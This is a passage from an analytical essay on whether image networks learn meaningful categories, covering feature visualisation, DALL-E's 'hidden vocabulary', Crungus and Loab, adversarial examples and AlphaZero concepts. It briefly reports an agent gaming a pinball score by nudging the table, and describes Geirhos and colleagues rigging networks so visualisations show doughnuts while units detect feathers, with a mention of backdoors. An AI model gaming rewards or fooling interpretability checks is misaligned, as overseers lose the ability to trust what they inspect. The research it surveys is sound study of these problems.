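Offert and Bell visualised output neurons of InceptionV3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and picked out by hand the pictures that showed something unexpected. The picture for "fence" contained the regular pattern of a fence and what looked like people shut in behind it. Offert and Bell checked the 1,300 training photographs labelled "fence" and found some such scenes, though not many. They inferred that a photograph of a person behind a fence would be more fence-like to the network than a photograph of the fence alone. They also gave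 one such photograph to Google's reverse image search, which returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing even though the person was prominent. They thought Google's system was probably connected to ImageNet, but admitted that they couldn't verify this.

The people in the picture probably come from the training photographs. The inference about fence-likeness needs a further test. An easy one would be to compare the scores for photographs of the same fence with and without someone behind it. The search result adds very little, because a photograph with a chain-link fence across it might lead any competent system to chain-link fencing.

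The picture for "sunglass" was messier, mixing sunglasses with parts of bodies and with landscapes reflected in the lenses. Many of the training photographs were close-ups of sunglasses that reflected the scenery or the photographer, which may again explain the mixture. Offert and Bell at first took the reflected landscapes for deserts. They later called the deserts a chimera and used their mistake as an example of how much outside knowledge people bring to these pictures.

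Nobody outside Yahoo can run the same check on open_nsfw. The hills may be like the reflections, or some of what Goh's viewers saw in them may be like the deserts.

### Doughnuts and feathers

A visualisation can be legible and have nothing to do with what a neuron does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which it happens.

They started with Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, and wired six units together. One existing unit responded to feathers and another to doughnuts. They added a detector that distinguishes photographs from the artificial pictures that arise during visualisation. It was right 99.49 per cent of the time, because visualisation starts from static and never gets very close to a photograph, which makes the two easy to tell apart. The detector blocks the doughnut signal for photographs and the feather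 signal for artificial pictures, and the last unit in the circuit copies whichever signal remains. That unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary photographs, but visualising it produces a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the network's last layer, which let them shuffle all of its visualisations. With a small change, they could make a unit show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also found a method that didn't need the detector. Visualisations produce much higher activations in a unit than photographs do, so the researchers added components that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only at those higher activations. In ResNet-50, a relative of open_nsfw, all 512 units of one layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and the accuracy didn't change.

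Goh had no reason to suspect sabotage, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that it may rarely be a realistic worry, so they also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. If the visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same class and 0 means as similar as two from different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the "cat" visualisation was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

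Some of this gap is harmless, because artificial pictures have unusual colours and edges, and early layers respond to those. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but point out that the mismatch continues into the middle layers, where other researchers have found units that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested the method of Olah and colleagues on output units, without an image generator, so the result may not apply to Goh's hills. Somebody could run the same comparison on open_nsfw with generated hills and real ones.

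They also gave a mathematical argument, which starts from what a visualisation tells us. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for picture x. An ideal visualisation finds the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. Anyone who wants to predict f(x) for a new picture can always guess the midpoint, and the error will never be more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. For any method and any unit, there is another unit whose activation is highest and lowest on the same two pictures, and for which the method's worst error is at least this large. The visualisations can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new picture's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. This holds for neural networks in general, including those trained in the ordinary way. Reliable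 prediction would require knowing much more about the unit, for instance that its activation is a linear function of a single number.

The theorem concerns what visualisations can guarantee, not how often they mislead people in practice. The input that activates a unit most can't establish how the unit responds to other inputs, but it may still be a useful guide. Olah and colleagues had already warned of a more ordinary problem: a genuine visualisation may show just one facet of what a unit responds to. A search finds a single extreme, while a set of real photographs also shows what activates the unit weakly and moderately.

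The doughnut image is a counterexample to the argument's second premise. It is coherent because of a learned category, but that category belongs to a different unit and plays no part in how the visualised unit sorts photographs.

### A language of birds and vegetables

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, offer a different kind of evidence. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reported that DALL-E 2, released by OpenAI in April 2022, seemed to have its own vocabulary. The model was bad at spelling, and when Daras and Dimakis asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, it drew farmers with gibberish underneath. When they used the gibberish as prompts, "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. They suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that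 had got at their crops.

Another image showed two whales talking about food, and using their subtitle as a prompt produced pictures of seafood. A longer phrase seemed to mean bugs. When a prompt joined it to the phrase for birds with the English word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis reported that the phrase for bugs worked about half the time and otherwise gave mostly other animals. The phrase for birds was more reliable, but in some artistic styles it gave flying insects. Much of the gibberish gave random pictures, and finding a dependable phrase took a lot of trial and error, in which they chose parts of the text and tested them. A phrase chosen this way will look more like a word than gibberish usually does, and it's hard to judge how surprising that is without knowing how many phrases failed.

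Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers an explanation for why DALL-E 2 produces birds from the made-up words "Apoploe vesrreaitais". DALL-E 2 reads text through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and CLIP splits unfamiliar words into fragments from its training data. The first fragments of "Apoploe" also occur in *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. Millière thinks these shared fragments may account for at least part of the effect, and that talk of a hidden vocabulary may be misleading.

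This is a hypothesis about one phrase, but Millière's own made-up words support it. He spliced together pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" to make "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Made-up words that only sound like place names also worked, such as "Woldenbüchel", which produced views of a German or Austrian village. The associations varied between models. "Farpapmaripterling", spliced from words for "butterfly", produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, an unrelated model with different training data. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced birds in DALL-E 2 and houses in DALL-E mini. Millière suspects that DALL-E mini drew French-looking buildings because the spelling looks French.

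If he is right, the apparent coherence came from familiar word parts. People also interpret new words through their parts, and a reader who knew the Latin names might guess that "Apoploe" was some kind of bird. The model had still learned to connect certain fragments with birds without anyone programming the connection, though as far as this evidence goes, it had not coined a word.

"Vocabulary" may overstate how DALL-E 2 handled even English words, which would make it hard to credit the model with a secret vocabulary. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that it didn't keep each word to a single role. Given a noun with two senses, it might draw both at once, and one word could change the appearance of two different things in the picture.

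### Crungus and Loab

In June 2022 the comedian Guy Kelly found that typing "Crungus" into Craiyon, the image generator formerly called DALL-E mini, produced much the same hairy, snarling, roughly human monster every time. Other people tried it, and Crungus briefly became famous as a creature that lived inside a machine.

Nobody has established where it came from. People suspected Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, but typing "Krampus" gave different pictures. Kelly wondered about orcs and about Oderus Urungus, a heavy metal singer who performed in a monster costume. The Krampus test doesn't rule Krampus out, because a made-up word can draw on fragments of several real words without giving the same picture as any of them.

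According to widely repeated but poorly documented reports, Crungus disappeared when Craiyon released a new version of its model in 2023. If so, Crungus depended on the details of one trained model, which counts against the idea that the model had discovered something that existed independently of it. The old model may still have had a category for Crungus, since a state can represent something in one network and have no counterpart in another.

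Loab is the name given to a woman who kept appearing in AI-generated images. In April 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, known online as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative prompts, which ask a model for a picture as unlike the prompt as possible. For the opposite of "Brando", the model produced a logo with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of the logo, to see whether Marlon Brando would come back. The model produced several pictures of a sad-looking older woman with inflamed red cheeks. When Swanson combined these with other pictures, many of the results were gory, and the woman kept appearing even after several rounds of mixing. Swanson published the pictures in September and wrote that the model reproduced her "more easily than most celebrities".

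The journalist Max Read looked through the pictures and was less impressed by Loab's persistence. Many of them were disturbing but didn't look much like her, and the ones people shared, including those in his own newsletter, were the ones that looked most like her. He also wasn't surprised that mixing a picture of a frightening woman with other pictures kept producing parts of her, especially her hair.

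Read also reports a geometrical explanation from Matthew Skala. A negative prompt directs the model toward a point far from the prompt in latent space, and there may be few such points. In a square room, the farthest point from wherever you stand is always one of the four corners. Many unrelated negative prompts could lead to the same place for a similar reason, even if the model has no category for what is there. Skala notes that this doesn't explain why that place contained Loab in particular, except that whatever was there had to look like something.

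Swanson has never named the software, so no one can repeat the experiment with other prompts and see how often Loab turns up. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) questions even whether Loab is a woman. It describes an androgynous figure with stubble on the upper lip and jaw, and argues that Swanson supplied the gender and the press then added the horror. It compares Loab to the spirit photographs of the 1860s, in which bereaved Americans hoped to find their dead. Swanson's selection and the viewers' expectations may therefore have supplied much of Loab's coherence, and the shape of the latent space perhaps some of the rest.

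### Two hundred invented words

The stories about Crungus and Loab began with a surprising picture. A better test is to choose the words before seeing what they produce, then count all the results. Fraser (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a preprint released in February 2026 before peer review.

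Fraser built 200 words out of phonesthemes, clusters of sounds that appear in English words with related meanings, such as the "gl" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". Each word joined a beginning like "cr" or "sn" to a middle like "udge" and an ending like "oid". For comparison, Fraser used 100 pronounceable words without such clusters, such as "diwoz", 50 strings of consonants, and four words already known to give consistent pictures, including "goblin" and "crungus". The model generated 16 pictures for each word or string, 5,664 in total.

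To measure consistency, Fraser used CLIP to find each picture's nearest neighbour, the picture most similar to it among all the others:

Purity@1 of a word = pictures whose nearest neighbour comes from the same word / 16

A word scores 1 if each of its pictures most resembles another picture of the same word, and 0 if none does. The phonestheme words averaged 0.371, or about six pictures in 16, the pronounceable controls 0.209, or about three, and the consonant strings 0.141. Scores varied widely within each group, and the phonestheme words averaged about half a standard deviation higher than the pronounceable controls.

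Even the consonant strings did much better than chance. If nearest neighbours were random, a picture would match its own word about 15 times in 5,663, a score of less than 0.003. Some consistency is therefore easy to achieve. The model receives the same text for all 16 pictures and is built to turn any text into a plausible picture, so even "wtxmtb", one of the consonant strings, scored a perfect 1. But half of the consonant strings scored 0, so a fixed prompt doesn't guarantee consistency.

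Seven of the phonestheme words also scored 1, and Fraser checked whether any had a real-world source. "Skogum" produced forests, and *skog* is Swedish for forest. "Drudgea" produced pictures resembling news media, probably because of the Drudge Report, an American news site. Fraser excluded "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom". That left three words: "snudgeoid", which produced robots; "crashax", which produced dune buggies; and "broomix", which produced a character in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser calls these genuine constructions from sound alone.

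But "crashax" contains "crash" as clearly as "crashor" does, and "broomix" contains "broom". Only "snudgeoid" remains if these words are held to the rule that removed the others, and it has the same ending as "android" and "humanoid". That leaves one perfect score in 200, which is no better than the result for the consonant strings.

The difference between the averages is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a few words, but English words inside the made-up ones may explain part of it too. Fraser's ten beginnings and ten middles make 100 pairs, and at least twenty of those are English words, including "sludge", "skunk", "gloom" and "sloth". The dictionary check excluded only complete words, so "slothus" would have passed. Repeating the comparison without made-up words that contain English ones would show how much the sounds contribute by themselves.

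The similarity score may favour differences that CLIP weights more heavily than people do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with the text half of CLIP, Fraser judged similarity with the image half of the same version, and the two halves were trained together. Fraser acknowledges that human judges would strengthen the result and that no other model has yet been tested.

Strings made of familiar English parts probably give more consistent pictures than other strings, which is a weaker form of Fraser's main finding. This agrees with Millière and makes a "Crungus" less mysterious, though "crungus" didn't get a perfect score, and "mushroom" was the only one of the four known words that did.

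### What coherence is evidence of

The search behind a visualisation guarantees that this particular picture activates the neuron strongly. If the picture shows a brook, the neuron responds to at least one brook-like pattern. That response is a fact about the network, even if the generator chose the brook and the viewer named it. Similarly, when "snudgeoid" keeps producing robots, training has probably connected some part of the word with robots, and the connection affects what the model draws. The coherence is evidence that the network has learned something, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a category matching the whole picture or the whole word.

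A category can also do its job without producing anything coherent. The "bell pepper" neuron in CaffeNet was trained to identify bell peppers, but an unconstrained search for images that activate it produces unrecognisable ones. With a generator added to the search, the same neuron may produce a recognisable pepper. The network is the same in both cases, so the coherence of the second image can't be what makes the neuron represent peppers. Sceptics and enthusiasts both make a mistake when they judge whether a category is meaningful by whether its images look like static or like recognisable things such as hills.

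Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but advise against using them to confirm what it does. Offert and Bell's sunglasses example shows why. The picture suggested equally vividly that the network had learned about reflected landscapes and about deserts, but the training photographs supported only the reflected landscapes.

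## Experiments on whether others can use what the network found

Some researchers test learned categories by passing on what one network has found to a second network, or to a person, and seeing whether it helps. This test doesn't depend on how pictures look to people. If the learner does better than chance on new cases, and nothing else in the lesson could have helped, the category must carry information about those cases. That is only the first of the four claims about Goh's hills, but even this claim is in doubt when the category looks like static to people.

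### Useful features and fragile ones

The best-known experiment of this kind came out of research on adversarial examples. Someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a good classifier will call it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change patterns that people can't see but that do help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes as glitches caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

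Their definitions use two labels, so let dogs be +1 and cats −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It might measure how furry the picture is. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label y:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

To find out how well the feature survives an attack, one first decides which changes to allow, such as all changes below a certain size. An adversary then picks the most damaging one for each picture:

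robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ

A feature is robustly useful if its robust usefulness is above zero, and useful but non-robust if its usefulness is above zero but its robust usefulness is below zero.

Suppose f averages 0.6 for dogs and −0.6 for cats, which makes its usefulness 0.6. Suppose also that an allowed change can shift f by 0.8 in either direction. The adversary pushes the dogs down to −0.2 and the cats up to 0.2, and the average agreement with the label becomes

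0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

The feature now points to the wrong animal more than to the right one. If the largest possible shift had been 0.1, the agreement would have fallen only to 0.5, and the feature would have been robust.

A change too small to see can produce a shift of 0.8. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours in each of 32 × 32 pixels. Let f be a weighted sum of those numbers in which every weight is 0.026 or −0.026, and suppose each number runs from 0 to 1. If the adversary moves each number by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, in the harmful direction, the sum changes by about 0.8.

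Ordinary training doesn't favour robust features over fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### Learning from the wrong labels

To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They trained an ordinary classifier and chose a new class for each training picture. They then altered the picture imperceptibly until the classifier put it in the new class, and changed the label to match. A person would see, for instance, many cats labelled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

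They made one version of the set by choosing the new class at random for each picture. For the other they used a fixed rule, under which every cat might become a "deer" and every deer a "dog". They used both CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, with these results on normal test photographs:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
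| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule produced the lower of the two results, but it is more impressive because everything visible in those pictures was paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from them what cats look like would label normal cats as deer. The network that scored 43.7 per cent must have learned from the alterations, because only they connected the pictures with the normal meaning of their labels.

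The same idea could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if different networks pick up the same fragile patterns from the same photographs. Buckner concludes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that such patterns can't just be quirks of one training set.

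### Bugs after all?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that contain nothing useful. The standard method alters a picture until the target network gives the wrong answer. Nakkiran also trained ten other networks on the same task and searched for changes that would mislead the target network but not the others.

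Nakkiran's altered pictures fooled the network under attack 98.6 per cent of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. For the standard method the figures were 99.6 and 52.1 per cent. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his pictures got 2.5 per cent of normal photographs right. It had learned to recognise the animals and vehicles, but under the wrong names. When he counted those names as correct, it scored 75.9 per cent.

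This is a valuable control for the original experiment. In both cases, the pictures have tiny alterations and a trained network assigns them the new label, but a second network learns something useful from only one of the two sets. So a network can treat inputs alike on a basis that is not useful to anyone else.

Nakkiran's results also suggest that the strength of the hidden patterns depends on the attack. When he used the standard method and limited how much any one pixel could change, the new network scored 23.7 per cent on the correct names and 40.4 per cent on the wrong ones, so it had learned more from the visible animals than from the alterations. When he limited the overall size of the change instead, the network scored 33.2 per cent on the correct names and 27.3 per cent on the wrong ones.

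He also showed that a network can be fragile when there is no subtle pattern to find. He trained one to tell almost black squares from almost white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. By the end of training it had memorised the wrong labels, and changing the pixels by 0.01 could reverse nearly all its answers. A simple rule based on brightness would have withstood changes of 0.9.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do. They also noted that Nakkiran's pictures did not fool other networks and were not useful for training them. This fits their view that adversarial examples carry over between networks that rely on the same useful features.

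Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the alterations were necessary. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He then discarded every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on these got 49.7 per cent of the test pictures right. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes and these labels, classified 91 per cent of the digits correctly.

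Wallace explains the result by saying that the labels leak information about the first network, so the second network is learning to copy the first. Engstrom and colleagues don't disagree, but they say it copies features. If the first network has learned that frogs tend to have green backgrounds, it may label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs, which would help it recognize real frogs.

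Wallace's result supports the claim that learned categories carry information, since even a network's mistakes can be used to learn something about normal photographs. But it also shows that a category can pass the test without being strange, because anyone can see a green background.

### What the fragile features might be

Goh, who made the open_nsfw pictures, contributed two of the replies. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), he looked for ways to construct such features from weighted sums of pixels. An attack always subtracts a fixed amount from the usefulness of a feature of this kind, as in the example of 0.6 and 0.8 above. He found two constructions, which he called "ensembles" and "containments", and either could produce those numbers.

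An ensemble adds up many weak clues. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, each of which agrees with the label by only 0.06. Their sum has a variance of 100, so one divides it by 10 to bring the variance back to 1, and the result agrees with the label by

100 × 0.06 / 10 = 0.6

Each clue is weak on its own, and a small change to all of them at once can reverse the combined result. Goh thought this was closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

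A containment mixes a good clue with a worthless one. Let g be a robust feature that agrees with the label perfectly, and let h be a fragile feature that has nothing to do with the label or with g. Combine them as

f = 0.6 × g + 0.8 × h

The usefulness of f is 0.6, all of it from g. If an attack can't move g but can move h by 1, it lowers f by 0.8, so the robust usefulness of f is −0.2. The definitions therefore class f as a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything informative in it is robust and might be plainly visible. Goh considered this a flaw in the definitions. Nakkiran called them vacuous, because any dataset has non-robust features under them.

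The experiment handles this case better than the definitions do. If the networks had relied on containments, the alterations would have changed only the worthless part. The new network would then have learned from the fixed-rule pictures to call cats deer, and it would have failed on normal photographs. It scored 43.7 per cent, so containments can't be the explanation, and Goh agrees with Ilyas and colleagues on this.

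The version with random labels is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh gave a simple classifier only ten robust features. After training on the randomly labelled pictures, it still got 23.5 per cent of the normal test right, so the alterations must have included some faint but robust clues. After training on the pictures labelled by the fixed rule, it got 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. As evidence for hidden information, it is therefore better to cite the fixed-rule result of 43.7 per cent than the random-label result of 63.3 per cent.

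### Useful for what?

All these networks learned by matching pictures to labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suspected that the fragile patterns were useful only for that task. They compared this ordinary training with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion, it removes noise.

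Li and colleagues used a different set of pictures from the original study. To make each one, they started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until one of the last layers of a classifier responded as it would to, say, a dog, then labelled it "dog". With an ordinary classifier, the picture still looked like the starting photograph, so any trace of a dog was in the fragile patterns. With a classifier trained to resist attacks, the picture looked more like a dog.

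They trained networks on these pictures by all four methods. To see what each network had learned, they added a simple classifier on top and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the fragile ones, which worked well for ordinary training but badly for the other methods.

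The fragile patterns found by other methods were just as specialised. Li and colleagues built pictures from the patterns of a contrastive network. A new contrastive network trained on these pictures scored 60 per cent, while networks trained on them by the other three methods scored between 10 and 19 per cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network will give a chosen answer whenever the mark appears. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a backdoor mark doesn't occur in normal photographs, and a network that had learned only the mark couldn't classify them. But the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained classified normal photographs far better than chance.

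A real feature also may not have to be useful for every task. A thermometer reading helps a doctor recognise a fever but doesn't help anyone draw the patient, and filling in missing patches of a picture is rather like drawing. Faint patterns make up very little of a picture, so a network can learn to restore pictures quite well without them. Li and colleagues show that the information in fragile patterns is narrow and is easier to pass on to a network with the same training objective, but they don't show that the patterns contain no information.

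Researchers still disagree about where adversarial examples come from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that they come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap and interfere with one another. If adversarial examples exploit this interference, they would be evidence of how the network stores information, but not necessarily of any useful pattern in the photographs.

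### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed adversarial pictures to about 1,800 people in eight online experiments and asked them to guess what a network would call each one. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that another group had generated to fool AlexNet, an image classifier. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet called a bagel.

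In the first experiment, participants saw 48 such patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a random alternative, and had to "think like a machine". They chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, which for the golden blob was a pretzel. Zhou and Firestone also offered all 48 labels at once, and then tested coloured static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with misleading textures. In each case, more than 80 per cent of participants did better than chance. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machines' mistakes.

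Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who guesses at random will match the machine on about one picture in 48. Someone who matches it on two is therefore above chance, even after disagreeing with it 46 times. Zhou and Firestone had also counted half of the people who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues worked out that by this method 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the machine. They went back to the data and calculated the average agreement instead:

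| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: any of 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Static: which of eight pictures fits the label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: any of the nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
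| Noise in a corner: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Solid objects: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct. The participants agreed with AlexNet 10 per cent of the time, about five times what guessing would give, so they extracted some information from the pictures, but they still disagreed with it nine times out of ten. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement, including one that AlexNet called a chain-link fence and that looked like one.

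Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were mostly using colours and simple shapes to rule out the less plausible labels. To test this, they took ten of the patterns and chose alternatives that shared those colours and shapes. For example, AlexNet had called a glowing orange curve a volcano, so participants had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Average agreement with AlexNet was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random.

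The choice of pictures also mattered. For each of the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues found one pattern that people considered a good likeness and one they considered a bad likeness. The network's confidence was the same for both, but people did much better than chance on the good ones and worse than chance on the bad ones. Agreement disappeared for some static-like pictures of digits and for new static that Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves. Choosing pictures on which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same answer did not help either. When the alternatives were plausible, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

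Zhou and Firestone had already given a partial answer. They chose pictures with visible patterns and didn't expect people to decipher pictures without them, such as the well-known photo of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after tiny changes across the whole image. Such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. A person may fail to see them because of limited eyesight, not because they have a different idea of a gibbon.

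Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main reason, because the same program had produced both the patterns people could read and the ones they couldn't. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. They also described an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs at people for about 70 milliseconds. The alterations made people slightly more likely to mistake a cat for a dog, but their accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent, whereas networks were confidently wrong.

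Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether people and networks see alike. But people's failures count for much less than their successes as evidence of whether a category carries information. A person looking at the fixed-rule pictures of Ilyas and colleagues sees only mislabelled animals and vehicles, but a network can learn enough from the same pictures to classify normal ones, so they contain information the person can't use. A failure may be due to the learner's eyes or training, or to the choice of examples, and it counts against the category only after all of these have been ruled out.

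The participants in these experiments also had hardly any chance to learn. Zhou and Firestone noticed that people got better at matching static to labels during the experiment, and suggested that training might help. (All eight pictures stayed on the screen, though, so people could also have improved by ruling out those they had already picked.)

### Teaching chess players

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from it. The researchers showed four top grandmasters prototype positions for these concepts, and the grandmasters improved at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, and that people can learn it.

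Chess provides an outside check on categories that people don't understand, because a good move improves a player's chances of winning whether or not anyone has a word for the idea behind it. AlphaZero had no human labels during training, so its categories can't be copies of them, as the hills in open_nsfw may be. A player can also learn a concept from positions without first putting it into words.

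Four players are very few, however. Suppose the lessons had no effect and each player was as likely to do better afterwards as worse. All four would still do better one time in sixteen:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

Players may also improve because they get used to an unusual kind of puzzle. A larger study could deal with both problems by giving a second group the same amount of practice with strong moves that don't illustrate the concept. If the group that practiced with the concept improved more, the concept would explain the difference.

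Even then, the grandmasters might not have learned AlphaZero's concept. A strong player who sees several surprising moves may explain them all with a familiar idea, such as giving up material for space, and this idea may lead to the right move in most similar positions. The player would have improved by studying the positions, but the player's category would differ from the machine's. Testing for this would require positions in which the familiar idea and AlphaZero's concept lead to different moves.

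If the grandmasters had learned nothing, that would have been weak evidence against the concepts, because only four people were tested, on a particular set of positions, and AlphaZero would still have beaten them.

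## Useful patterns that may still be artefacts

The fragile patterns in the CIFAR-10 photographs helped a new network label pictures it had never seen, so they can't all be random noise. Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that they still may not be real features of frogs and deer, because they could be artefacts. An artefact can help with prediction as much as a real feature can.

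### Flares, checkerboards and overshoots

Lens flare is a familiar example of a useful artefact. When a camera points towards a strong light such as the sun, the photograph may contain bright discs and streaks. Someone could use them to work out where the sun was and how brightly it shone. But the discs and streaks were not in the scene, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun.

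Human senses produce artefacts too. When Buckner worked in Germany, he cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though the shimmer wasn't a feature of the forest.

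Early neural networks for generating pictures often covered them with a faint checkerboard, a well-known artefact. These networks enlarge a small grid of numbers into a picture by turning each number into a patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches can overlap unevenly. If each patch is three pixels wide and the next one starts two pixels further along, two patches cover every second pixel. The checkerboard can contain useful information about where the edges of objects usually are, but it is still a flaw in the picture. Once researchers understood the cause, they could reduce the pattern by enlarging the picture in a different way.

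Buckner's most precise example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1, stays there for half a second, drops back to −1 for half a second, and then repeats. Engineers often approximate such a signal by adding up sine waves, each one faster and smaller than the last:

sum = (4/π) × [sin(2πt) + sin(6πt)/3 + sin(10πt)/5 + …]

Here t is the time in seconds since the last upward jump. The sum rises past 1 just after the jump before settling down:

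| Sine waves added | Highest point | Time after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 0.25 seconds |
| 5 | 1.182 | 0.05 seconds |
| 125 | 1.179 | 0.002 seconds |

Adding more waves makes the peak narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but the peak stays about 0.18 too high. At any fixed moment after the jump, the sum eventually settles at 1, but it is always near 1.18 at some moment closer to the jump. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump but gives a poor estimate of the signal's value there.

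### Snow behind the wolves

In the Clever Hans effect, by contrast, the network relies on something that really is in the picture. In a well-known demonstration, researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, and it learned to detect snow. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut.

Boge describes a network that scored better than people at a pinball video game. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen influenced its decisions and found that the flippers did not. The network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it. A real pinball machine would soon have ended the turn. Physicists face a more serious version of the problem when they train networks on simulated collisions to find unknown particles. The simulation has to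 assume a mass for the particle, and a network that learns to look for that mass may miss a particle with a different one.

Snow and lens flare are different problems, and different changes expose them. The snow detector would fail on photographs of wolves in summer, whatever the camera, while a different lens would change the flare even if the sun stayed in the same place.

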